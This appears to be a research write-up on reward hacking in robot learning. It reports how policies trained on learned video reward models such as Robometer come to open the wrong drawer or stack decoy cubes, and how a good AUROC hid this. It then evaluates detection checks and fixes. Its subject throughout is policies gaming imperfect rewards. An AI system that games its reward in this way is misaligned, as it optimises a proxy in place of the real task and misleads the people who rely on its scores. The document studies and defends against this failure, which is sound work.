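The policy turns noise into short sequences of movements. Each training run adjusts 251.7 million of the policy's parameters over 5,040 practice episodes. The researchers then test the final policy on 512 fixed starting conditions and label the outcomes using the simulator's record of the drawer positions, which the reward models never receive.

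They compared four training rewards:

- Robometer's predicted probability of success at the end of the episode
- RoboReward's score for the episode, rescaled to run from 0 to 1
- Robometer's published training recipe, which combines progress scores, a cost per step and a success detector
- true completion, which is the middle drawer's final opening divided by 54 mm, up to a maximum of 1

The initial policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The table shows changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals of roughly ±3 to ±5.

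| Training reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures | Upper drawer opened, whether or not the task succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer's recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

When trained with Robometer, the robot learned to open drawers but did not get better at choosing the right one. Before training, successes made up 55% of the episodes that ended in either a success or a wrong-object failure. This share was 52% after training with Robometer and 66% after training with true completion.

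An episode counts as successful even if the robot opens both drawers, so even the gain in success is less impressive than it looks. The researchers later added three training runs each for Robometer and true completion. Over all eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, and about half of that gain came from episodes in which the robot also opened the upper drawer.

The difference between Robometer and true completion is unlikely to be due to chance. In the first ten runs, five with each reward, wrong-object failures rose by at least 9.2 points with Robometer and by at most 4.1 with true completion. Only two of the 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five separate the results this completely, so p = 2/252, or about 0.008. The results for the two rewards didn't overlap in the extra runs either.

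The researchers repeated the comparison with a different drawer layout and a policy that had already trained on both reward models. With Robometer, success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures rose by 3.8 points. With a version of the true-completion reward given at every step, success rose by 13.3 points and wrong-object failures fell by 1.6 points, though that decrease could be due to chance.

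They also matched each episode before training with the episode that began from the same starting conditions after training. Over five Robometer runs, 302 ordinary failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Most of the new wrong-object failures therefore replaced attempts that had achieved little.

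### The same policies on a real robot

The researchers next ran the simulation-trained policies on a real Franka arm, without further training. The cabinet had the same dimensions as the simulated one. For each reward, they tested three policies from separate training runs, with 40 trials per policy. They also ran the initial policy 120 times.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
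| Initial | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The wrong-object rate was 14.2 percentage points higher with Robometer than with true completion (95% interval about 4 to 25 points). Each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in at least 9 of its 40 trials, while no completion policy did so in more than 5.

The evidence that the unwanted behaviour carries over from simulation to the real robot is stronger than the evidence that task performance improves there. Success on the real robot was 6.7 points higher after Robometer training than before it, but the interval is ±9.2 points, so this gain could be due to chance.

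### How a good AUROC hid the problem

A standard test of Robometer would not have revealed the danger. On the initial policy's 512 episodes, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 for separating successes from all failures, but for wrong-object failures alone it was 0.539, close to guessing.

There were 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, which gives these comparisons:

| Comparison | Pairs | AUROC |
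|---|---|---|
| Success against wrong-object failure | 88 × 72 = 6,336 | 0.539 |
| Success against other failure | 88 × 352 = 30,976 | 0.914 |
| Success against any failure | 37,312 | 0.850 |

Wrong-object failures make up 17% of all failures, so

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would have been about 0.76. The many attempts that open neither drawer are easy to recognise, and they largely determine the overall AUROC.

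The mean score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-object failures, compared with 0.32 across all episodes. Because both outcomes scored well above the overall mean, the KL-penalty rule correctly predicts that both will become more common.

*CriticHack* also tests whether Robometer's score depends on which drawer the instruction names. The researchers kept the same videos and changed only the instruction:

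| Instruction | Mean score for successes (middle drawer) | Mean score for wrong-object failures (upper drawer) |
|---|---|---|
| "Open the middle drawer" | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| "Open the top drawer" | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| "Pick up the cup" | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Robometer distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but not one drawer from another. When the instruction was changed to name the top drawer, videos of the middle drawer scored higher than under the original instruction. RoboReward's scores showed the same error.

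Robometer chose which of two videos fitted an instruction with 97.6% accuracy, but those pairs showed different tasks, so it could often choose correctly from the action alone. The drawer test keeps the action the same and changes only its target, which is much harder for the model. The same difficulty could arise if a robot must insert a peg into one of several similar holes.

### Predictions for stacking

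The drawer results fit the rule about average scores, but researchers can often find an explanation that fits after the fact. *CriticHack* therefore makes predictions for a second task before training. The robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The decoy is either blue or almost the same red as the target cube.

The initial policy mostly chooses a cube by its position, so it cannot easily favour the target without also favouring the target's position. Stacking the decoy means not stacking the target, so it is more useful to compare the scores for these two outcomes than to compare either score with the average over all episodes.

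Robometer gives higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position. The table shows how this affects the scores of three arrangements. The decoy's mean score in the last row combines the published averages for the two colours.

| Target's position and decoy colour | Mean score for stacking the target | Mean score for stacking the decoy | Prediction for decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after training |
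|---|---|---|---|---|
| First position, near-red decoy | 0.55 | 0.67 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Second position, near-red decoy | 0.73 | 0.52 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| First position, near-red or blue decoy | 0.67 | 0.45 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the first arrangement, training on true success instead of Robometer eliminated the decoy stacks, so the learned reward had caused their increase to 69%. In the other two arrangements, training on Robometer also eliminated the decoy stacks, and task success reached 88% and 84%.

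The last arrangement shows that errors in the reward can sometimes cancel out during training. Robometer correctly gives the blue cube a low mean score, 0.17, when it comes from the second position. Because the policy tends to choose the same position for both decoy colours, this low score also trains it to avoid the near-red decoy. A reward's accuracy on one kind of failure is therefore not enough to predict what a policy will learn.

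These results strongly support the rule, because the researchers fixed the predictions in advance and swapping the two cubes was enough to reverse the outcome. However, the three arrangements come from a single task, and training started from the same policy in each.

### Runs in which success fell

In the main drawer experiments, success and wrong-object failures rose together. In another set of runs, training over-optimised the reward and success fell. These runs kept the policy fixed and changed only how often it used each of 24 noise sequences, so training could concentrate on the few sequences with the highest average scores.

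In one drawer run, the results over 64 test episodes were as follows:

| Policy | Successes | Wrong-object failures | Mean Robometer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Trained with Robometer | 4 | 54 | 0.79 |
| Trained with true completion | 54 | 1 | 0.62 |

The policy that almost always opened the wrong drawer scored higher than the one that usually opened the right drawer. Training on true completion with the same 24 sequences produced the successful policy, so it could be learned.

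In all five drawer runs of this kind with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose and success fell, although in two runs the fall in success was small enough to be due to chance. The pattern also appeared with LIV, a model that scores how well the final image matches the instruction. In four stacking runs with LIV, success with the blue decoy fell from 15–24 episodes out of 64 to 2–6.

Across both tasks and both reward models, only 11 of the 20 runs showed a clear rise in wrong-object failures. None of the six drawer runs with LIV did, even though policies severely gamed LIV's scores in the stacking task.

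### The success detector

Robometer's published recipe ends an episode when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. *CriticHack* applied this detector to 4,464 drawer episodes collected during the runs with 24 noise sequences:

| Outcome | Episodes | Share detected as success | Average step of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 2,009 | 73% | 295 |
| Wrong-object failure | 1,130 | 89% | 236 |
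| Other failure | 1,325 | 2% | 297 |

The detector was more likely to accept the wrong drawer than the right one. It also accepted the wrong drawer about 60 steps earlier on average, which gives a higher total reward because the recipe penalises each step. At these detection rates, about 41% of detected successes were failures.

Yet the same model with the same threshold made no false detections while the robot practised moving the bowl. Engineers therefore cannot measure a reward model's false positive rate on one task and assume it holds for another, because the rate depends on which failures the policy produces and whether the model can distinguish them from success. The bowl test had only 18 detections, too few to rule out occasional errors.

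### Wrong objects and harmful contact

*CriticHack* shows that training can reinforce a mistake about which object to use, such as opening the wrong drawer. This mistake need not involve harmful contact, since the robot can grip the handle gently and pull the drawer smoothly. The paper's outcome labels do not record how hard the robot pulls or whether it hits anything on the way.

The experiment in *Robometer* is more relevant to physical contact. When π₀ tried to put the corn in the pot, it sometimes hit the dish rack and got stuck. *Robometer* reports that training with the learned reward taught the robot to avoid errors such as collisions. This is encouraging, but a collision that traps the arm also prevents success, so even a reward that measures only task progress would discourage it. The success rates don't show whether training also reduced collisions that leave the robot able to finish.

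The rule about average scores suggests that training could make those collisions more frequent. For example, a robot might sometimes insert a peg gently and sometimes force it in, with both outcomes scoring 0.9 because the reward model receives only images. If most other attempts score 0.2, training will make both kinds of insertion more common. If forcing the peg is also more reliable, the robot may use force more often. To test this, an experiment could train one group of policies on the learned reward and another on a reward that also penalises excessive force, and record peak force and collisions before and after training.

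## Ways to detect and reduce gaming

*CriticHack* describes a way to check a reward before training policies on it. This takes fewer resources than training policies and counting their collisions, which reveals a bad reward only after training is over.

### A check before training

The check looks for a specific failure that scores well above the policy's usual attempts, which a good AUROC can hide. It has four steps:

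1. Run the initial policy once on a fixed set of starting conditions.
2. Label each episode as a success, the suspect failure or some other failure.
3. Score every episode with the reward intended for training.
4. Compare the suspect failure's mean score with the mean score of the episodes it competes with, which are those it could replace as the policy changes. If the suspect failure scores higher, expect training to make it more common.

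*CriticHack* applied these steps in nine studies, each with a different combination of task, starting policy and reward. In the five studies where the check predicted a problem, training on the learned reward raised the rate of wrong-object failures by 5.3 to 68.8 percentage points compared with training on the true outcome. In the other four, the estimated difference was zero. All nine predictions were correct, and the researchers made seven of them before training. They are weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, because they cover only two tasks and several studies share a starting policy.

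The fourth step requires some judgement about which episodes to compare wrong-object failures with. In the drawer task, such a failure can replace any other episode, so we compare it with the average over all episodes. In the stacking task, we compare it with the target stacks, because the policy mostly chooses a cube by its position. Swapping the target and the near-red decoy barely changed the share of stacks made from the first position, which was 74% and 78% for the two placements in one scene, and 17% and 23% in the other.

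Using the average over all episodes there would have caused false alarms in the two arrangements where training eliminated the decoy stacks, because those stacks averaged 0.52 and 0.45, above the overall averages of 0.34 and 0.30.

The check used 120 to 512 episodes per study, compared with 5,040 for one training run. In simulation, the episodes can be labelled from the recorded positions of the objects, but on a real robot a person has to watch the videos to label them. At half a minute per video, 512 videos take about four hours to watch and 5,040 take 42 hours.

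A small sample can be enough for a clear warning when the difference in scores is large. Only ten of the initial policy's 120 trials on the real robot ended in a wrong-object failure, but Robometer's mean score was 0.59 for those ten and 0.10 overall. The researchers had already trained the policies, so this was not a prediction.

Detecting rare failures takes more episodes. If a failure occurs in 1% of attempts, there is a 30% chance that it won't appear in 120 episodes, and a less than 1% chance that it won't appear in 512. Episodes collected before training can't reveal behaviour that the policy acquires only during training, however many there are, so it makes sense to repeat the check on partly trained policies.

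### Checking for table strikes

To apply the check to table strikes, engineers first need a label that doesn't depend on the reward model. A force sensor can supply one, for example by marking any peak above a set limit while the peg is outside the hole. Suppose 200 episodes give these results:

| Outcome | Episodes | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion without a strike | 40 | 0.80 |
| Strike, then insertion | 10 | 0.78 |
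| Strike, no insertion | 50 | 0.20 |
| Other failure | 100 | 0.20 |

The overall average is 0.35. The 60 episodes with a strike average 0.30, so an engineer who gives them all the same label gets no warning. If the engineer separately labels the episodes in which an insertion follows the strike, those episodes score 0.78, and the check predicts that they will become more common.

Both predictions can be correct at once. Under the KL-penalty formula with β = 0.2, the share of episodes with a strike falls from 30% to 20%, while the share with a strike followed by an insertion rises from 5% to 16%. A test of the peg's final position would count every episode in that 16% as a success. Engineers should therefore label how the robot treated the objects separately from whether it completed the task.

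### Retraining on the policy's own episodes

If the check predicts trouble, the reward has to change. One approach is to train it on the kind of episode it will have to score. Kim and colleagues do this with REDS, which starts from a reward model trained only on expert demonstrations. They then repeat three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward model and save episodes from its practice.
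2. Use the reward model to identify the subtask in every frame. If the match between a frame and the subtask's description falls below a threshold, mark the subtask as failed and give the rest of the episode that subtask's number, so that the target reward stops rising.
3. Train the reward model further on the demonstrations and the new episodes together.

Kim and colleagues ran two rounds of retraining for the simulated tasks and one for the real furniture task. Retraining raised the precision of subtask identification by about 21 percentage points on imperfect episodes and lowered it by about 2 points on expert demonstrations. It also improved the policies on both simulated tasks they used to test it, opening a door and opening a drawer.

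The imperfect test episodes came from policies trained on a hand-written reward. They show that REDS got better at following clumsy attempts, but they don't test REDS against a policy that has learned to exploit it.

The method also relies on the reward model to label its own training data. If a peg beside the hole closely matches the description of inserting a peg, step 2 doesn't mark it as a failure, and step 3 reinforces the mistake. A stricter threshold catches more of these cases but also rejects more subtasks that were done correctly. Kim and colleagues set the threshold at the 75th percentile of the match scores in expert demonstrations, so three quarters of the expert frames fall below it. Lower thresholds led to worse policies. For the furniture task, they corrected some wrongly rejected subtasks by hand.

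### Lowering scores on unfamiliar images

Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, use the policy's episodes without labelling them at all. Their reward model receives a start image, the current image and a goal image. It predicts progress as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². In an expert video where these images are frames i, j and g, the target for the mean is

(j − i)/(g − i)

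The reward is μ − 0.4·H, where H is the entropy of the predicted distribution. Entropy rises with variance, so an uncertain prediction receives a lower reward. The entropy penalty does not correct for predictions that are confident but wrong, which can easily occur when the policy reaches situations that no expert video contains.

Ayalew and colleagues therefore add what they call adversarial push-back. For images from the policy's recent episodes, the model learns to predict 90% of its current estimate. The loss is

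L = KL(N(0.9·μ, 1/(g − i)²), N(μ̂, σ̂²))

where N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, μ is the current estimate, held fixed, and μ̂ and σ̂² are the outputs that training adjusts. If a peg beside the hole scores 0.80, the first target is 0.72 and the next is 0.65. After ten updates that each reach their target, the score is 0.28. Training on the expert videos continues at the same time and keeps the scores of familiar successes from collapsing.

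ProgAgent, by Tan and colleagues, uses a harsher target. It pulls predictions on the policy's episodes towards a wide normal distribution with a mean of zero, whatever the current estimate is.

A simplified model with squared errors shows how push-back and expert training balance. Take a group of images that the network cannot tell apart. A share w of them comes from demonstrations with the label y, and the rest comes from the policy. With a target of 0.9·μ for the policy's images, the score settles where

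μ = w·y + (1 − w)·0.9·μ

which gives μ = w·y/(0.1 + 0.9·w). With a target of zero, it settles at w·y.

| Share of the images that come from demonstrations | Final score, target of 0.9·μ | Final score, target of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% of y | 50% of y |
| 10% | 53% of y | 10% of y |
| 5% | 34% of y | 5% of y |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows the intended effect. A peg that visibly sits beside the hole appears in no demonstration, so its score falls to zero. But if the peg looks inserted in the camera image, the network groups it with real insertions, and push-back lowers the scores of both.

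Push-back can also penalise a new way to succeed. If corrected insertions are rare in the demonstrations, they lose most of their score even though they complete the task. As the policy improves, a larger share of the images that push-back marks down come from its own successes.

Something like this may have happened when Ayalew and colleagues trained policies on six Meta-World tasks, including peg insertion, with five runs per task. Push-back improved the results considerably, especially for opening a door and using a hammer. But in the simplest task, reaching a position, performance peaked after about 10% of training and then declined, though less so without push-back. The researchers suspect that push-back was penalising behaviour that had become almost as good as the expert's.

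The evidence for ProgAgent's version of push-back is weaker. Tan and colleagues report that success dropped substantially without it, but they tested this on only one task, closing a window. They also describe a failed episode's score curve partly by how they expected it to look. Neither set of experiments counted false positives, so the better policies are only indirect evidence that push-back reduced gaming.

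One safeguard is to exclude confirmed successes from push-back, but someone would have to confirm them, and avoiding that work is one of the method's main attractions.

### Re-rendering the scene

*CriticHack* fixes its drawer reward by changing the images, without changing the reward model. The wrong-object failures earned high scores because the robot visibly moved something. After each simulated episode, a program copies the simulator's record of the scene, puts every object that the instruction does not name back where it started, and renders the frames again for Robometer to score. If the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new frames show the arm moving while both drawers stay where they were.

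On the initial policy's episodes, this cut the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes kept most of their score, at 0.61 compared with 0.64. The check therefore predicted no increase in wrong-object failures, and the training results agreed:

| Training reward | Success | Wrong-object failures | Upper drawer opened, whether or not the task succeeded |
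|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| Robometer on re-rendered frames | +14.1 | +1.9 | +4.7 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The entries are changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals of about ±3 to ±5. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had raised the rate of decoy stacks from 20% to 69%, the re-rendered reward eliminated them and raised the success rate from 19% to 82%.

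Only the training needs a simulator. On the real robot, the drawer policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original Robometer reward. Success rates were about the same, at 18.3% and 17.5%.

Two simpler repairs did not work. The researchers tried setting the reward to zero whenever an unnamed object moved, but successful episodes often nudge the other drawers, so they lost their reward too. They also tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer", but the difference separated successes from wrong-object failures with an AUROC of only 0.19, far worse than guessing. As a control, the researchers rendered the final scene again without moving anything back, and wrong-object failures still increased. The improvement therefore comes from resetting the objects, not from the second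 rendering.

Re-rendering corrects only errors that involve objects the instruction doesn't name. It doesn't correct errors about a peg that is beside the hole instead of in it, because the instruction names the peg. It also doesn't lower the score for striking the table.

The method can hide damage. If the robot knocks over a glass on its way to the hole, the program puts the glass upright again before Robometer scores the episode, so designers who care about the glass need a separate penalty for disturbing it. The method also requires a list of objects that should stay still, which is harder to write when the robot has to clear something out of the way.

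### True labels and human review

Another fix is to use evidence from outside the reward model. *CriticHack* trained a small classifier on 384 drawer episodes, using success labels from the simulator. The classifier's only inputs are features from the policy's camera images. It gave wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.05, below the overall average of 0.12. The researchers then used it as the training reward in runs that started from the policy already trained on both reward models.

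| Training reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Classifier | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer × classifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |

Multiplying the scores gives an episode a high reward only if both models score it highly. This removed the increase in wrong-object failures, but it worked no better than the classifier alone. On this task, a few hundred true labels helped more than a general reward model trained on a million episodes.

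The choice of episodes probably helped the classifier. Three quarters of the 384 came from policies in earlier runs, and some of those policies had trained on the learned reward, so the classifier could learn from the mistakes that this reward encourages. The classifier is specific to this task, and a new task would need new labels.

People can provide labels where a simulator can't, and labelling the highest-scoring episodes is the best use of their time. *CriticHack* ranked 20,992 episodes from the initial policy and ten training runs by their Robometer score. Of the top 16, 13 were wrong-object failures, whereas a random sample of 16 would have contained about three. The top 16 were all successes when the episodes were ranked by the classifier instead. Watching a few top-scoring videos after each stage of training is therefore a quick way to look for gaming.

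Reviewers make mistakes too, as with the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object. They need a second camera angle to see when a peg is beside the hole instead of in it, and a force recording to tell when a peg goes in under damaging pressure.

### Force limits

A force limit deals with harmful contact directly, because the sensor reading doesn't depend on how the scene looks. A designer can add a collision penalty like the one Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues used to a learned reward, but the penalty has to be large enough.

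In the table-strike example, subtracting 0.1 for each strike leaves a strike followed by an insertion at 0.68, still far above the average. At β = 0.2, its share doubles from 5% to about 11%. To make this outcome rarer from the start of training, the penalty c has to bring it below the new average. Since 30% of the episodes contain a strike, this means

0.78 − c < 0.349 − 0.3·c

so c has to be greater than about 0.62. A smaller penalty can work eventually, once clean insertions have replaced most of the low-scoring failures, but until then the robot will hit the table more often on its way to an insertion.

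A policy can also learn to press just below the force limit, and a wrist sensor won't register the robot's elbow hitting a shelf. A limit low enough to protect a fragile part may penalise the light contact that the robot uses to find the hole. The limit also won't catch a peg set down gently in the wrong place. The designer needs to test for that outcome separately, for example with a switch at the bottom of the hole.

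### Reward ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same episode. To be cautious, a designer can use the lowest score or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. This addresses errors that only one model makes. Suppose five models score the peg beside the hole at 0.95, 0.50, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Using the first model alone would give a reward of 0.95, while using the lowest score would give 0.30. *CriticHack* cites a 2024 paper by Coste and colleagues, which found that ensembles help to reduce over-optimisation.

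Using several reward models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If each of five models wrongly accepts 10% of failures, all five will accept the same failure only once in 100,000 cases if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they all make the same mistakes. Models trained on the same videos can share an error because they learned the same misleading cue or because the videos contain no examples of that failure. Adding more models that use the same cameras won't help if those cameras don't show whether a screw is tight.

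Robometer and RoboReward have different designs and outputs, yet they make the same mistake about the drawers. Their mean scores on the initial policy's episodes in *CriticHack* show what would happen if a designer averaged them:

| Reward | Successes | Wrong-object failures | All episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
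| Average of the two | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

The last row is a calculated average, and *CriticHack* did not train a policy on it. Wrong-object failures still score far above the overall mean, so the check predicts that training on the average would make them more common too. Taking the lower score for each episode could give a different result, which can't be calculated from these averages. But both models score the wrong drawer almost as highly as the right one, so an ensemble would have little disagreement to use.

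An ensemble is more likely to help if its members use different evidence, for example a camera-based reward, a force limit and a switch in the hole. Even then, a high camera score can outweigh the switch if the designer averages the members' outputs and gives the switch only a small weight.

### Weaker optimisation

Designers can also leave the reward as it is and train less, either by stopping early or by using a larger KL penalty. *CriticHack* tested policies at four points during training. The table compares Robometer with the combined reward, Robometer multiplied by the classifier, and gives changes from the initial policy in percentage points:

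| Training completed | Robometer: success | Robometer: wrong-object failures | Combined reward: success | Combined reward: wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +1.1 | +0.7 | +3.2 | −0.4 |
| 50% | +3.1 | +2.0 | +8.6 | −0.7 |
| 75% | +6.2 | +2.7 | +12.6 | −1.5 |
| 100% | +8.4 | +3.8 | +15.5 | −0.6 |

Stopping the Robometer runs after a quarter of the training would have prevented most of the increase in wrong-object failures, but would also have lost most of the gain in success. These runs never improved success without adding wrong-object failures. Halfway through training, the combined reward had raised success as much as Robometer did by the end, with no increase in wrong-object failures. The policies trained on the combined reward moved slightly further from the initial policy than the Robometer policies did at every stage, so weaker optimisation doesn't explain their better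 results.

Training less slows the growth of an error but does not correct it, because the reward still gives the failure the same score. It helps most when further training would lower true success, as in the drawer runs limited to 24 noise sequences. To stop near the peak in true success, engineers have to measure it during training, because the learned reward may not show the peak.
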